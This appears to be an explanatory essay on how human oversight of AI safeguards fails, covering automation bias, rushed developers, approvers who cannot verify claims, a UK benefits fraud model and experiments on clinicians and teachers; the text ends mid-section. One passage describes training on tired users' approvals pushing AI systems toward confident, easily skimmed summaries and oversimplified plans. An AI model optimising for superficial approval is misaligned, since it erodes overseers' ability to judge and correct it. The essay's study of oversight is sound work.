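# Designing AI safeguards for users who over-trust, developers who rush and approvers who cannot check technical claims

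## Where AI safeguards depend on people, and three ways people fail them

An AI safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Some safeguards run automatically, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs. Many others work only when a person acts, such as when a doctor compares a suggested diagnosis with the scan or an engineer writes the test that would expose a fault. Human oversight means a person monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. Organisations rely on it because automatic measures have gaps. The second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

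AI safeguards depend on three groups of people. Users receive the system's output and act on it. Developers build and test the system and its controls. Approvers, such as managers, board members, buyers and regulators, must consent before an organisation can buy, release or keep using the system. All three groups take shortcuts that are predictable enough for a designer to plan for.

### A benefits-screening tool, from building to daily use

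Suppose a benefits agency wants a tool to screen claims for housing support, similar to systems that governments run. The tool scores each new claim for the risk that it is wrong, whether through fraud or honest error. Claims with low scores go straight to payment, and the rest go to a caseworker, whose screen shows the score and a short reason, such as an unusually high rent.

The developers train the tool on old claims that investigators marked as sound or unsound. Someone on the team has to ask how those investigators chose their cases, because a tool trained on the files of an office that mostly investigated young men may keep flagging young men. The team also has to test the tool on claims it wasn't trained on and break the results down by age, nationality and disability. Finally, developers have to write and test the controls around the model: a rule that sends incomplete claims to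 a person without scoring them, a log of every decision, and a switch that turns the screening off.

The agency's director of operations then has to approve the tool. She receives a summary that gives its accuracy as 92%, and the safeguard at this point depends on her asking what that number means. If 5 claims in 100 are bad, a program that flags nothing is accurate on 95% of claims. She can therefore learn almost nothing from the 92% figure about how many bad claims the tool finds or how many good ones it delays.

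Once the tool is in use, a caseworker has to open the file for each flagged claim, weigh the documents and decide. Some laws now require this step. A supervisor has to check a sample of the claims the tool let through, since nobody else will look at them. Someone has to read the appeals and be willing to use the off switch. When the developers retrain the model, it has to be tested and approved again.

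### The shortcuts

The caseworker's shortcut is to accept the output unchecked. She sees a high score, finds the one-line reason plausible and stops the payment without opening the file, which would have explained the high rent (a wheelchair-accessible flat, for example).

Developers leave out or weaken a control to meet a deadline. For example, the data for the breakdown by disability will arrive three weeks after launch, so the team ships with only the overall test and postpones the breakdown. In another case, the rule for incomplete claims sends so many files to staff that the pilot misses its target, so a developer loosens the rule. Commercial developers face similar pressure. Bengio and colleagues note that competition may force AI companies to trade off faster releases against investment in reducing risk.

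The approver signs a technical claim on trust because she cannot rerun the test and may not know which question would expose its weakness. The people who could tell her are the ones asking for her signature. When an agency buys the tool from a company, the gap between what she knows and what the developers know is wider, because much of what AI developers know about their products is proprietary.

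People can fail in these ways without being lazy or acting in bad faith. For a caseworker with a long queue, every check takes minutes and usually finds nothing, so skipping it can look sensible.

### How one failure hides another

Each shortcut would do limited harm if the next person made up for it, but each person tends to assume that somebody else will. The director signs because the developers have tested the tool. The developers test it only lightly because a caseworker will look at every flag. The caseworker trusts the flag because experts tested the tool and a director approved it.

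The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), whose members study how people work with technology, criticises this arrangement from the user's point of view in its policy statement *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. Organisations often expect people to use their own knowledge to compensate for an AI system's faults, but those faults are hard to see. Even developers may not know what biases a system acquired in training, and users, who had no part in building it, know less.

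The shortcuts can also distort the records that should reveal them. Suppose the invented tool flags 1,000 claims, of which 300 are wrong. If caseworkers examine every file properly, they stop 300 payments, and the agency's records show that the tool was right 30% of the time. Suppose instead that they examine only 600 files properly and confirm the other 400 flags without looking. They stop about 180 payments from the files they examined and all 400 from the files they didn't. The records then show about 580 confirmed flags, so the tool appears to be right 58% of the time. The figure is higher only because caseworkers checked less, and it goes into the next summary for the director.

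Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a system of this type to assess the fraud risk of requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's transparency record from December 2025, calls human intervention and decision the "ultimate safeguard". Staff receive high-risk requests mixed with control cases, see no risk rating and are not told that a model made the referral, so they cannot simply defer to a score. However, the record lists required training as "N/A".

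An earlier fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), defends keeping the model in use partly on the grounds that a human always reviews the evidence and that the model is around three times more effective than random selection at identifying high-risk requests. The assessment counts a referral as correct when a human decision maker then refuses payment, so the model's measured effectiveness depends on that person's judgement. Hiding the source of the referral stops simple deference to the model from skewing the comparison, but it doesn't protect against errors that staff and model share, such as treating the same innocent oddity in a claim as suspicious.

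The claim of a threefold improvement is also a good example of what an approver has to judge, because its meaning depends on how common fraud was in the random group. If 1 request in 100 in that group were fraudulent, the model would be right about 3 times in 100, but if 20 were, it would be right about 60 times. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department's top official later told MPs the model had directly saved less than £5m over three years, through some 7,000 requests that staff rejected after review. The department pays around 1.4 million advances a year. DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost. Its own assessment found that some age groups were more likely to be referred even though their referrals were less likely to be correct, and it promised to retrain the model while continuing to run it. *DWP Tests AI To Select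 Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK) reports that the department is now trialling machine learning to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, and has repeated its assurance that staff will always make the decision.

### Terms for what goes wrong

Automation bias means following automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, as when the caseworker reads "high risk" and never opens the bank statements. The emphasis on looking for and weighing evidence comes from research on automated guidance in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to fully process what they already have.

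An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the caseworker stops a valid claim because the tool flagged it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when she pays a claim with a forged tenancy agreement because the score was low. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines errors of commission more narrowly, as following wrong advice despite holding information that contradicts it. The difference matters when someone has to assign blame, because a person who had the evidence is in a different position from one who never looked.

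Complacency means that people monitor automation less closely after it has been reliable for a while, so they can end up checking a better tool less carefully. After three months in which every flag she checked proved right, the caseworker stops opening attachments. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift.

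A default is what happens if the person changes nothing. If the screen opens with "stop payment" already selected, a hurried caseworker stops the payment. Friction is the effort an action requires. When confirming a flag takes one click and overruling it takes a written explanation, friction discourages overruling, which the safeguard depends on. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort.

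### The opposite failure

People can also trust these tools too little. A caseworker who overrules every flag is no safeguard, because she pays the forged claims along with the honest ones. Rejecting correct advice is usually called under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, trace it to causes that include confidence in one's own ability and algorithm aversion, a tendency to regard a system's advice as inferior.

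The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a caseworker relies on a tool appropriately when she stops the forged claim it flagged but pays the tenant of the accessible flat, whom it flagged wrongly. She has to tell the two cases apart, and neither her general attitude to the tool nor how often she agrees with it shows whether she can. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone can score well by accepting everything from an accurate system without judging any of it.

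*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a way to measure the difference, based on what the person thought before seeing the advice. It distinguishes four outcomes, which cover the cases where the person and the system disagree and one of them is right.

| | The person was right, the AI is wrong | The person was wrong, the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps the first decision | Correct self-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
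| The person switches to the AI's answer | Over-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

A measure that covers only one column can mislead, because an intervention that makes people stubborn will improve the results in the left-hand column and worsen those in the right-hand column.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support increased them by 86.6%. When the system failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without alerts. If we take the first two averages at face value and assume otherwise similar cases, the alerts would reduce errors overall as long as the system was wrong in fewer than about 40% of cases. This estimate treats every error as equally bad, which is a large simplification when some of the missed ones could have been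 lethal. Still, telling prescribers to ignore the alerts would lose a large benefit.

### Blind trust as practitioners describe it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes software security guidance, describes some of these failures in a short cheat sheet, *Blind Trust*. It covers citizen developers, people who build applications with AI assistants or ready-made blocks, often without security training. The cheat sheet groups their mistakes under invented characters.

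OWASP's character "Trusting Tina" asks an AI tool for a script with restricted permissions, receives one with administrative access and deploys it without question. OWASP classes this as automation bias. "Speedy Steve" is rushing to meet a deadline and takes the first login template he finds on a public marketplace, which contains a hidden program that mines cryptocurrency on his company's servers. He shows the availability heuristic, here a preference for whatever is easiest to reach. "Baseline Ben" receives a first block of code with a security hole and builds the rest of his application around it. This is anchoring, or undue attachment to a starting point. Tina is both a developer and a user of the AI, so the same person can over-trust and rush, but none of the characters is an approver.

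The first remedies are secure defaults that are hard to disable and a library of vetted components, because developers often take the easiest route. The next are training, guidance inside the development tool and an automatic audit before release. In the longer list of risks that the cheat sheet comes from, OWASP advises security teams to assume blind trust and design for people who will not check.

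That advice is sensible, but it is guidance rather than evidence. Tina, Steve and Ben are illustrations, and OWASP offers no data on how often real developers behave like them and no test of whether the remedies change their behavior. The entry's four references are news and opinion pieces, including a university news item about a study of enhancement technologies.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

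Testing such advice takes several kinds of evidence. Mathematical models can show when a sensible person would stop checking, given assumptions about effort and attention. They can explain why people might stop checking but cannot establish that they do.

Experiments can establish cause because the researcher decides who sees a wrong answer, but they are removed from real work. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them used novices. Research on users is still much the strongest part of the evidence. Fewer studies cover developers working to a deadline. For approvers, the experiments mostly test other people who must judge what they cannot verify, so applying the results to a director deciding whether to approve an AI tool is an inference.

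Field trials test a changed screen, default or checklist during ordinary work, where a remedy that succeeded in the laboratory may become less effective. Workplace records cover far more decisions, but a log of accepted outputs is not enough to distinguish sound agreement from unchecked agreement. Bengio and colleagues also report that researchers have limited access to data on how people use AI systems. In surveys and interviews, people can explain their decisions, but they may misremember or be less than candid. Laws and official guidance establish what overseers and approvers must do, which may differ from what they do in practice. Inquiries come closest to showing how an approver works, because investigators can reconstruct who knew what before the approval was signed. But inquiries follow disasters, so they cannot show how often similar approvals did no harm.

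## Models of why people stop checking

People may skip a check because it takes more effort than it is worth to them. Researchers have also explained unchecked acceptance by how much evidence a person wants before objecting, by fading attention and skill, and by the presence of other checkers. These explanations lead to different predictions, so evidence can count against one without counting against the others.

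### Cost and benefit

A caseworker is deciding whether to open a file that the benefits tool has flagged. Let p be the chance that the tool is wrong, d the chance that her check would reveal the error, L the loss she suffers if the error gets through, and c the cost of checking. If she considers only her own costs, she should check when

p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, a check finds 60% of errors, a missed error causes her 60 minutes of rework and a check takes 2 minutes. A check then saves her 0.01 × 0.6 × 60 = 0.36 minutes on average but takes 2. She would have to spend five and a half hours opening about 167 files to find one error and save an hour of rework.

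Now suppose the loss is 2,000 minutes and falls entirely on the claimant, who spends the time on phone calls, an appeal and borrowing money for the rent. Each check now saves the claimant 12 minutes on average. The caseworker's own L is zero, so even a ten-second check takes more of her time than it saves. Most caseworkers care about claimants, and L can include that concern, but on these figures she would have to count at least a sixth of the claimant's loss as her own for a check to be worth her time.

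Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, used similar arithmetic to defend computer users who ignore security advice. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, advice that prevents it completely is worth following only if it takes each user less than one second a day. Banks also appeared to refund almost all losses from online fraud, so careful users would mostly have been saving the banks money. By Herley's estimates, following the advice would have taken users more time than the attacks did, so ignoring it was sensible for users as a whole. The caseworker's check, by contrast, is well worth making, but she has little reason of her own to make it.

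A working day contains many such decisions. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the advantages and disadvantages to themselves as well as to the organisation, and that managers should treat employees' willingness to comply as a limited budget. They expect compliance to fall once that budget is used up. If they are right, an agency that adds a check on low-risk claims may lead staff to skip an existing check on high-risk claims. Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a limit exists, but they can't show how much people will do before they reach it.

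The cost-benefit model predicts that people will check more when checking becomes easier or when errors have worse consequences for them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), using five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, participants accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, where following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further, and participants also relied less on wrong answers when accuracy earned them more money. These results fit the model, but the participants were protecting their own earnings, so the studies provide little evidence about people whose mistakes harm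 strangers.

The model is also hard to disprove. People act on what they believe p to be, and any behaviour can look sensible if an observer is free to assume any belief, so a fair test has to set or measure what people believe. Those beliefs can drift over time. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated people who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. The simulation assumes that people learn the truth about the AI only when they verify, and that unchecked use leaves them with a vaguer and more favourable impression of it. If real caseworkers learn this way, one who stops opening files also stops finding out how often the tool is wrong, so her estimate of p can stay low while the tool gets worse.

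### The threshold for objecting

A caseworker who does open the file still has to decide whether she has enough evidence to overrule the tool. Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions made on unclear evidence. If the signal is a wrong output, a hit is objecting to a wrong output, a miss is accepting one, and a false alarm is objecting to a correct output.

How often a person misses a wrong output or raises a false alarm about a correct one depends partly on sensitivity, which is how well she can tell the two apart. Signs of error are stronger on average in wrong outputs than in correct ones, but their strengths overlap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity as the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The rates of misses and false alarms also depend on her threshold, which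 is how strong the evidence must be before she objects. If her threshold rises, she raises fewer false alarms and misses more wrong outputs, even though her sensitivity is unchanged.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is

threshold = (chance the output is right ÷ chance it is wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

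The table gives the results for an invented reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, for whom a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. A threshold of 99 means she objects only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right.

| Outputs that are wrong | Best threshold | Wrong outputs she accepts | Right outputs she objects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16% | 16% |
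| 10% | 9 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer misses a larger share of errors when they are rare because most outputs that look suspicious turn out to be right. If she kept a threshold of 1 when only 1% of outputs were wrong, then in 1,000 outputs she would catch about 8 of the 10 errors but also object to about 157 correct outputs. That threshold would still be best if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be in medicine. But if her manager complains about every delay and never hears about missed errors, she has good reason to raise her threshold.

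A warning system should change the threshold too. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best policy is to use a lower threshold after an alert and a higher one without an alert. Suppose that 5% of claims are forged, and that the tool flags 80% of the forged claims and 10% of the sound ones. Only about 1.2% of the unflagged claims are forged, so a caseworker should want stronger evidence before she stops one of them. Some errors of omission therefore result from using a good tool sensibly.

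Overall accuracy can hide a change in the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that works from hypotheses, warns that people can perform equally well with two designs while making different kinds of error. It also reports that experts are not immune to the shift. In a benefits office, the kind of error matters because accepting a wrong flag harms an honest claimant, while overruling a correct one means the office pays a bad claim.

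If rarer errors only raise reviewers' threshold for flagging an output, reviewers should miss a larger share of errors and also raise fewer false alarms. If they miss a larger share without raising fewer false alarms, a higher threshold cannot explain the change, and they have probably become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

### Attention and skill

Automation itself may cause that decline. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that operators lose skill and awareness as an automated system takes over more of the work, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. A caseworker who used to assess every claim knew what an ordinary honest file looked like. If she now sees only the files a tool has flagged, she gets less practice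 at recognising those flagged by mistake.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) focused more on attention. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cite them for the point that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably. If nothing bad happens for some time, people can develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". This happens easily when errors are rare. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that all 50 flags a caseworker accepts unchecked are right. Even if some are wrong, she may not find out, since some claimants never appeal.

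Mitchell and colleagues extend these ideas to AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe. The agent can produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, and its repeated requests for permission can lead to approval fatigue. She also does less of the underlying work, so her skills fade, and a beginner may never acquire them.

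They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on user signals, including whether people approve of what the system did. A tired user approves quickly, especially when the explanation reads smoothly. If developers treat that approval as evidence of good work, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user even less careful. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as what people approve differs from what they would approve after proper scrutiny.

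Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. They argue that better explanations and logs will not solve the problem, because using explanations takes the same attention and judgement that are wearing down. They also doubt that training on human preferences will make oversight unnecessary, because that training depends on the judgement of the same worn-down people.

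Their position paper relies partly on indirect evidence. Some of the studies it cites concern people who use AI to do a task, such as essay writers whose brain activity showed weaker connectivity, rather than people who supervise AI for months. The argument also combines tiredness during a shift with loss of skill over a career. These problems need different remedies, since a break can restore attention but won't bring back a skill that someone has stopped practising.

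A direct test would plant known errors in the work that new and long-serving overseers check, with the same pay and error rate for both groups. If supervising erodes skill, long-serving overseers should catch fewer errors than equally experienced colleagues who have kept doing the task themselves. If they catch as many or more, the claim about lost skill is wrong, at least for that job. Offering a bonus can help distinguish this explanation from the cost-benefit model, because a bonus can persuade someone to check the work but cannot quickly restore the skill needed to check it.

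### Several checks in a row

An organisation may accept that every reviewer misses some errors and rely on having several reviewers. Suppose three people check the same work and each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that an error gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

The checks are independent if an error the first person missed is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If the second and third checkers trust the first completely, they catch nothing and 200 errors get through. Partial trust also lets more errors through. If each later checker misses 60% of the errors that reach her, the total missed is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.2%, which is nine times the figure for independent checks. The total is sure to stay at or below 20% only if the first checker works as carefully as she would alone. If she relaxes because two colleagues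 will check after her, and misses 40%, the three checkers together can miss more errors than she would alone.

Checkers can also make the same mistake without trusting each other. A very good forgery may fool all of them, and people who read the same misleading summary will probably draw the same wrong conclusion. Another checker therefore helps most when she has different evidence from the others.

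*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers of oversight that could meet this condition. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual AI reports, a system designer watches for declining performance across many cases, and a compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports. Patient reports can reveal errors that the radiologist missed, but the designer's figures may not show them if every report the radiologist left unchanged is counted as correct.

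People also copy colleagues who do the same job. In Biswas's simulations, seeing others accept answers unchecked made unchecked use more attractive. The average loss from unchecked acceptance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51, on a scale where 1 would mean accepting a completely wrong answer every time. Making other people's checking visible reversed this trend. When simulated users learned only from each other's experience of the AI, their opinions converged but the average loss hardly changed. The simulation shows that copying is enough to make unchecked acceptance spread, but it contains no data on real offices.

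Organisations can test whether reviewers rely on earlier checks by giving them all the same work with planted errors and telling only some that a colleague has already approved it. If both groups catch the same share of errors, trust in earlier checks is not the problem. Reviewers may still miss the same errors because some are hard for everyone to see.

### What an effective overseer needs

These models explain why a person might fail to act, while Sterz and colleagues ask what she needs in order to succeed. Their answer has four conditions:

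- Causal power: she can change the system or its effects, for example by stopping it or overruling an output.
- Access to the relevant facts, which they call epistemic access: she knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it.
- Self-control: she can choose a course of action and carry it out, which is difficult for someone who is exhausted or whose job is so dull that her mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting aim that prevents her from trying.

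The caseworker who accepts a flag without reading the file has the power to release the payment, but she gives up her access to the facts. Sterz and colleagues connect automation bias with this lack of access. They say learned carelessness could also be a failure of self-control, or a sign that a person's intentions no longer fit the job.

The developer who postpones the test for disabled claimants knows it is missing and could ask for a delay. He fails the condition of fitting intentions because he has put meeting the deadline ahead of reducing the risk. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in recruitment, where one person has to correct unfairness in an AI system's ranking and also invite only the candidates who appear best.

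The approver lacks access to the relevant facts. Even if she is conscientious and free to refuse, she may be unable to tell whether the developers' figures justify approval. If her superiors would launch the tool whatever she decided, she also lacks causal power, and her signature is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that makes no real difference. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues wrote mainly about people who supervise a system, so applying their conditions to developers and approvers extends their idea.

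The conditions also affect blame, because Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. An agency that allows 20 seconds per file therefore has a weak case for blaming a caseworker who missed something on page nine. Holding her accountable could make her more attentive, but requiring a report each time she overrules the tool could discourage her from overruling it.

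### Is unchecked acceptance a bias?

The behaviour called "automation bias" can be sensible, although the term suggests faulty thinking. When a check takes the caseworker 2 minutes and saves her 0.36 minutes, she saves time by skipping it. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude from their maze studies that over-reliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable result of how people think. They don't mean that people consciously do the calculation.

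Accepting a wrong answer doesn't prove bad judgement either. Biswas describes an AI that is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. If accepting its answers unchecked is the best available policy, a person who follows that policy perfectly still loses an average of 0.15 points per task. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), which reports an experiment on fault detection, points out that nobody can judge over-reliance without first defining how much checking would be best. Extensive checking doesn't always help, and people often make a system's results worse when they step in to improve them.

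People who check more when the pay rises may still be biased, because they may check much less than would benefit them. The clearest evidence of bias would come from people who understood the effort and risks involved and still skipped checks that would have benefited them. Another sign would be someone following the tool despite contrary evidence already on her screen, since the effort of looking for evidence can't explain that.

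Such evidence is hard to obtain outside a laboratory, partly because the right answer may be in dispute. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but counting missed unfair outputs requires agreement about what is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment tool whose provider sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether the employer's overseer must accept that standard, and therefore which of her decisions count as errors. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision.

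What an agency should do depends on why the caseworker stops checking. If she underestimates how often the tool is wrong, showing her the results of a carefully checked sample may be enough. If she knows the error rate and skips the file because the loss falls on someone else, a course on automation bias won't change her incentives. Her managers would have to give her time for the check and count wrongly stopped payments when they assess her work.

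## Experiments on users who receive AI advice

In the standard experiment on AI advice, participants judge a series of cases whose correct answers the researchers know. Each case comes with a suggestion from an AI system, or from something participants believe is one, and the researchers make some of the suggestions wrong. They then compare the answers people give after wrong advice with those of people who received correct advice or none.

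The choice of comparison affects what the result means. If people do worse with wrong advice than with no advice, the advice has misled them. If the comparison is with people who received correct advice, part of the difference may only be the help that correct advice gave.

### Doctors and wrong suggestions

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and that 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

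| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. It helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of those mammograms.

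Those were errors of commission, but Sánchez also describes a small study of errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Qazi and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other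 half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians scored an average of 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physician's first-choice diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

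These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 22 physicians. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 people as enrolled, but the results cover only 44.

Training may have helped the physicians, but it did not fully protect them from the AI's errors. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference could combine harm from the errors with the loss of useful advice. Harm from the errors probably accounts for a large part of it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which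 incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

### Would a colleague's error do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the physician trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A mistaken note from a senior colleague might have lowered the scores just as much. The objection is sound given the trial's design. The researchers varied whether the advice was right, but both groups received it from ChatGPT, so they could not tell whether the source mattered.

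To settle whether physicians are misled more by AI than by human experts, a trial would also need two groups who believed their advice came from a human expert. One would receive the same errors in the same words as the AI group, and the other would receive the correct advice. Any extra drop in scores that errors caused under the AI label would be the part due to automation, while an equal drop under both labels would mean that physicians are no more susceptible to errors from AI.

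*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) compares AI with a medical test rather than a person. The researchers gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a diagnostic signal for urinary tract infections. They kept its accuracy constant and varied whether it appeared as an AI prediction or as the result of a dipstick, a common urine test.

Incorrect advice can harm patients whether doctors over-trust AI in particular or any confident source, but the remedy may differ. If the problem is general, teaching doctors about AI's particular weaknesses will leave much of it in place. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert, which supports the view that the problem is general.

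A much larger experiment on teachers found a difference, but only in one direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek schoolteachers one student exercise each, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise's five answers were already labelled correct or incorrect, so a fair mark was easy to work out. The suggested mark was too harsh for exercises with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those with one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI grading system, then asked them for their own mark.

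The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would be 3 points out. On average, teachers were about 1.4 points out when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark and 1.6 when they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the error under the human label. For the lenient mark, teachers were about 1.9 points out when they thought it came from a colleague and 1.8 when they thought it came from an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

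Press accounts disagree about what this means. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, wrote that teachers corrected the AI's harsh marks more than a colleague's, but the paper reports that they corrected the AI's less. Its "grading fairness gap" is the error left after the teacher has given a mark, so a larger gap means a weaker correction. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one of the researchers' universities, reports the direction of the effect correctly.

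The teacher experiment therefore supports much of the objection. Teachers gave marks far from the fair one even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, and the AI label increased the error modestly in one of the two situations. No group graded the exercise without a suggested mark, so some of the remaining error may have had other causes.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, and they use a statistical analysis to attribute most of the effect to how able teachers thought the AI grader was. But the teachers rated the grader's ability after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying that mark. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers thought human graders more able than AI in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

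The label had a clear effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology. Monash Business School describes them as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, because the estimates for some groups overlap with those for their counterparts.

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, also varied the label on the advice. They asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or made by AI, with guidance labelled as coming from humans or from an AI. Half of the faces were real, and the guidance was right half the time, so always following it was no better than guessing. Among people told the guidance came from an AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, whereas trust in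 humans made no difference among people told it came from humans.

Pearson and colleagues conclude that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people. But their comparison is weaker than a randomised one because it relies on attitudes participants already held, and people who like AI may differ in other ways that affect how they judge faces. The questionnaire about trusting humans also does not exactly match the one about AI.

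Hiding the source of a suggestion, as the Department for Work and Pensions does with its fraud referrals, cannot stop people from following a mistake they would also have followed from a colleague.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person still thinks about the problem but hands part of the task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator.

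Three experiments tested the idea with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

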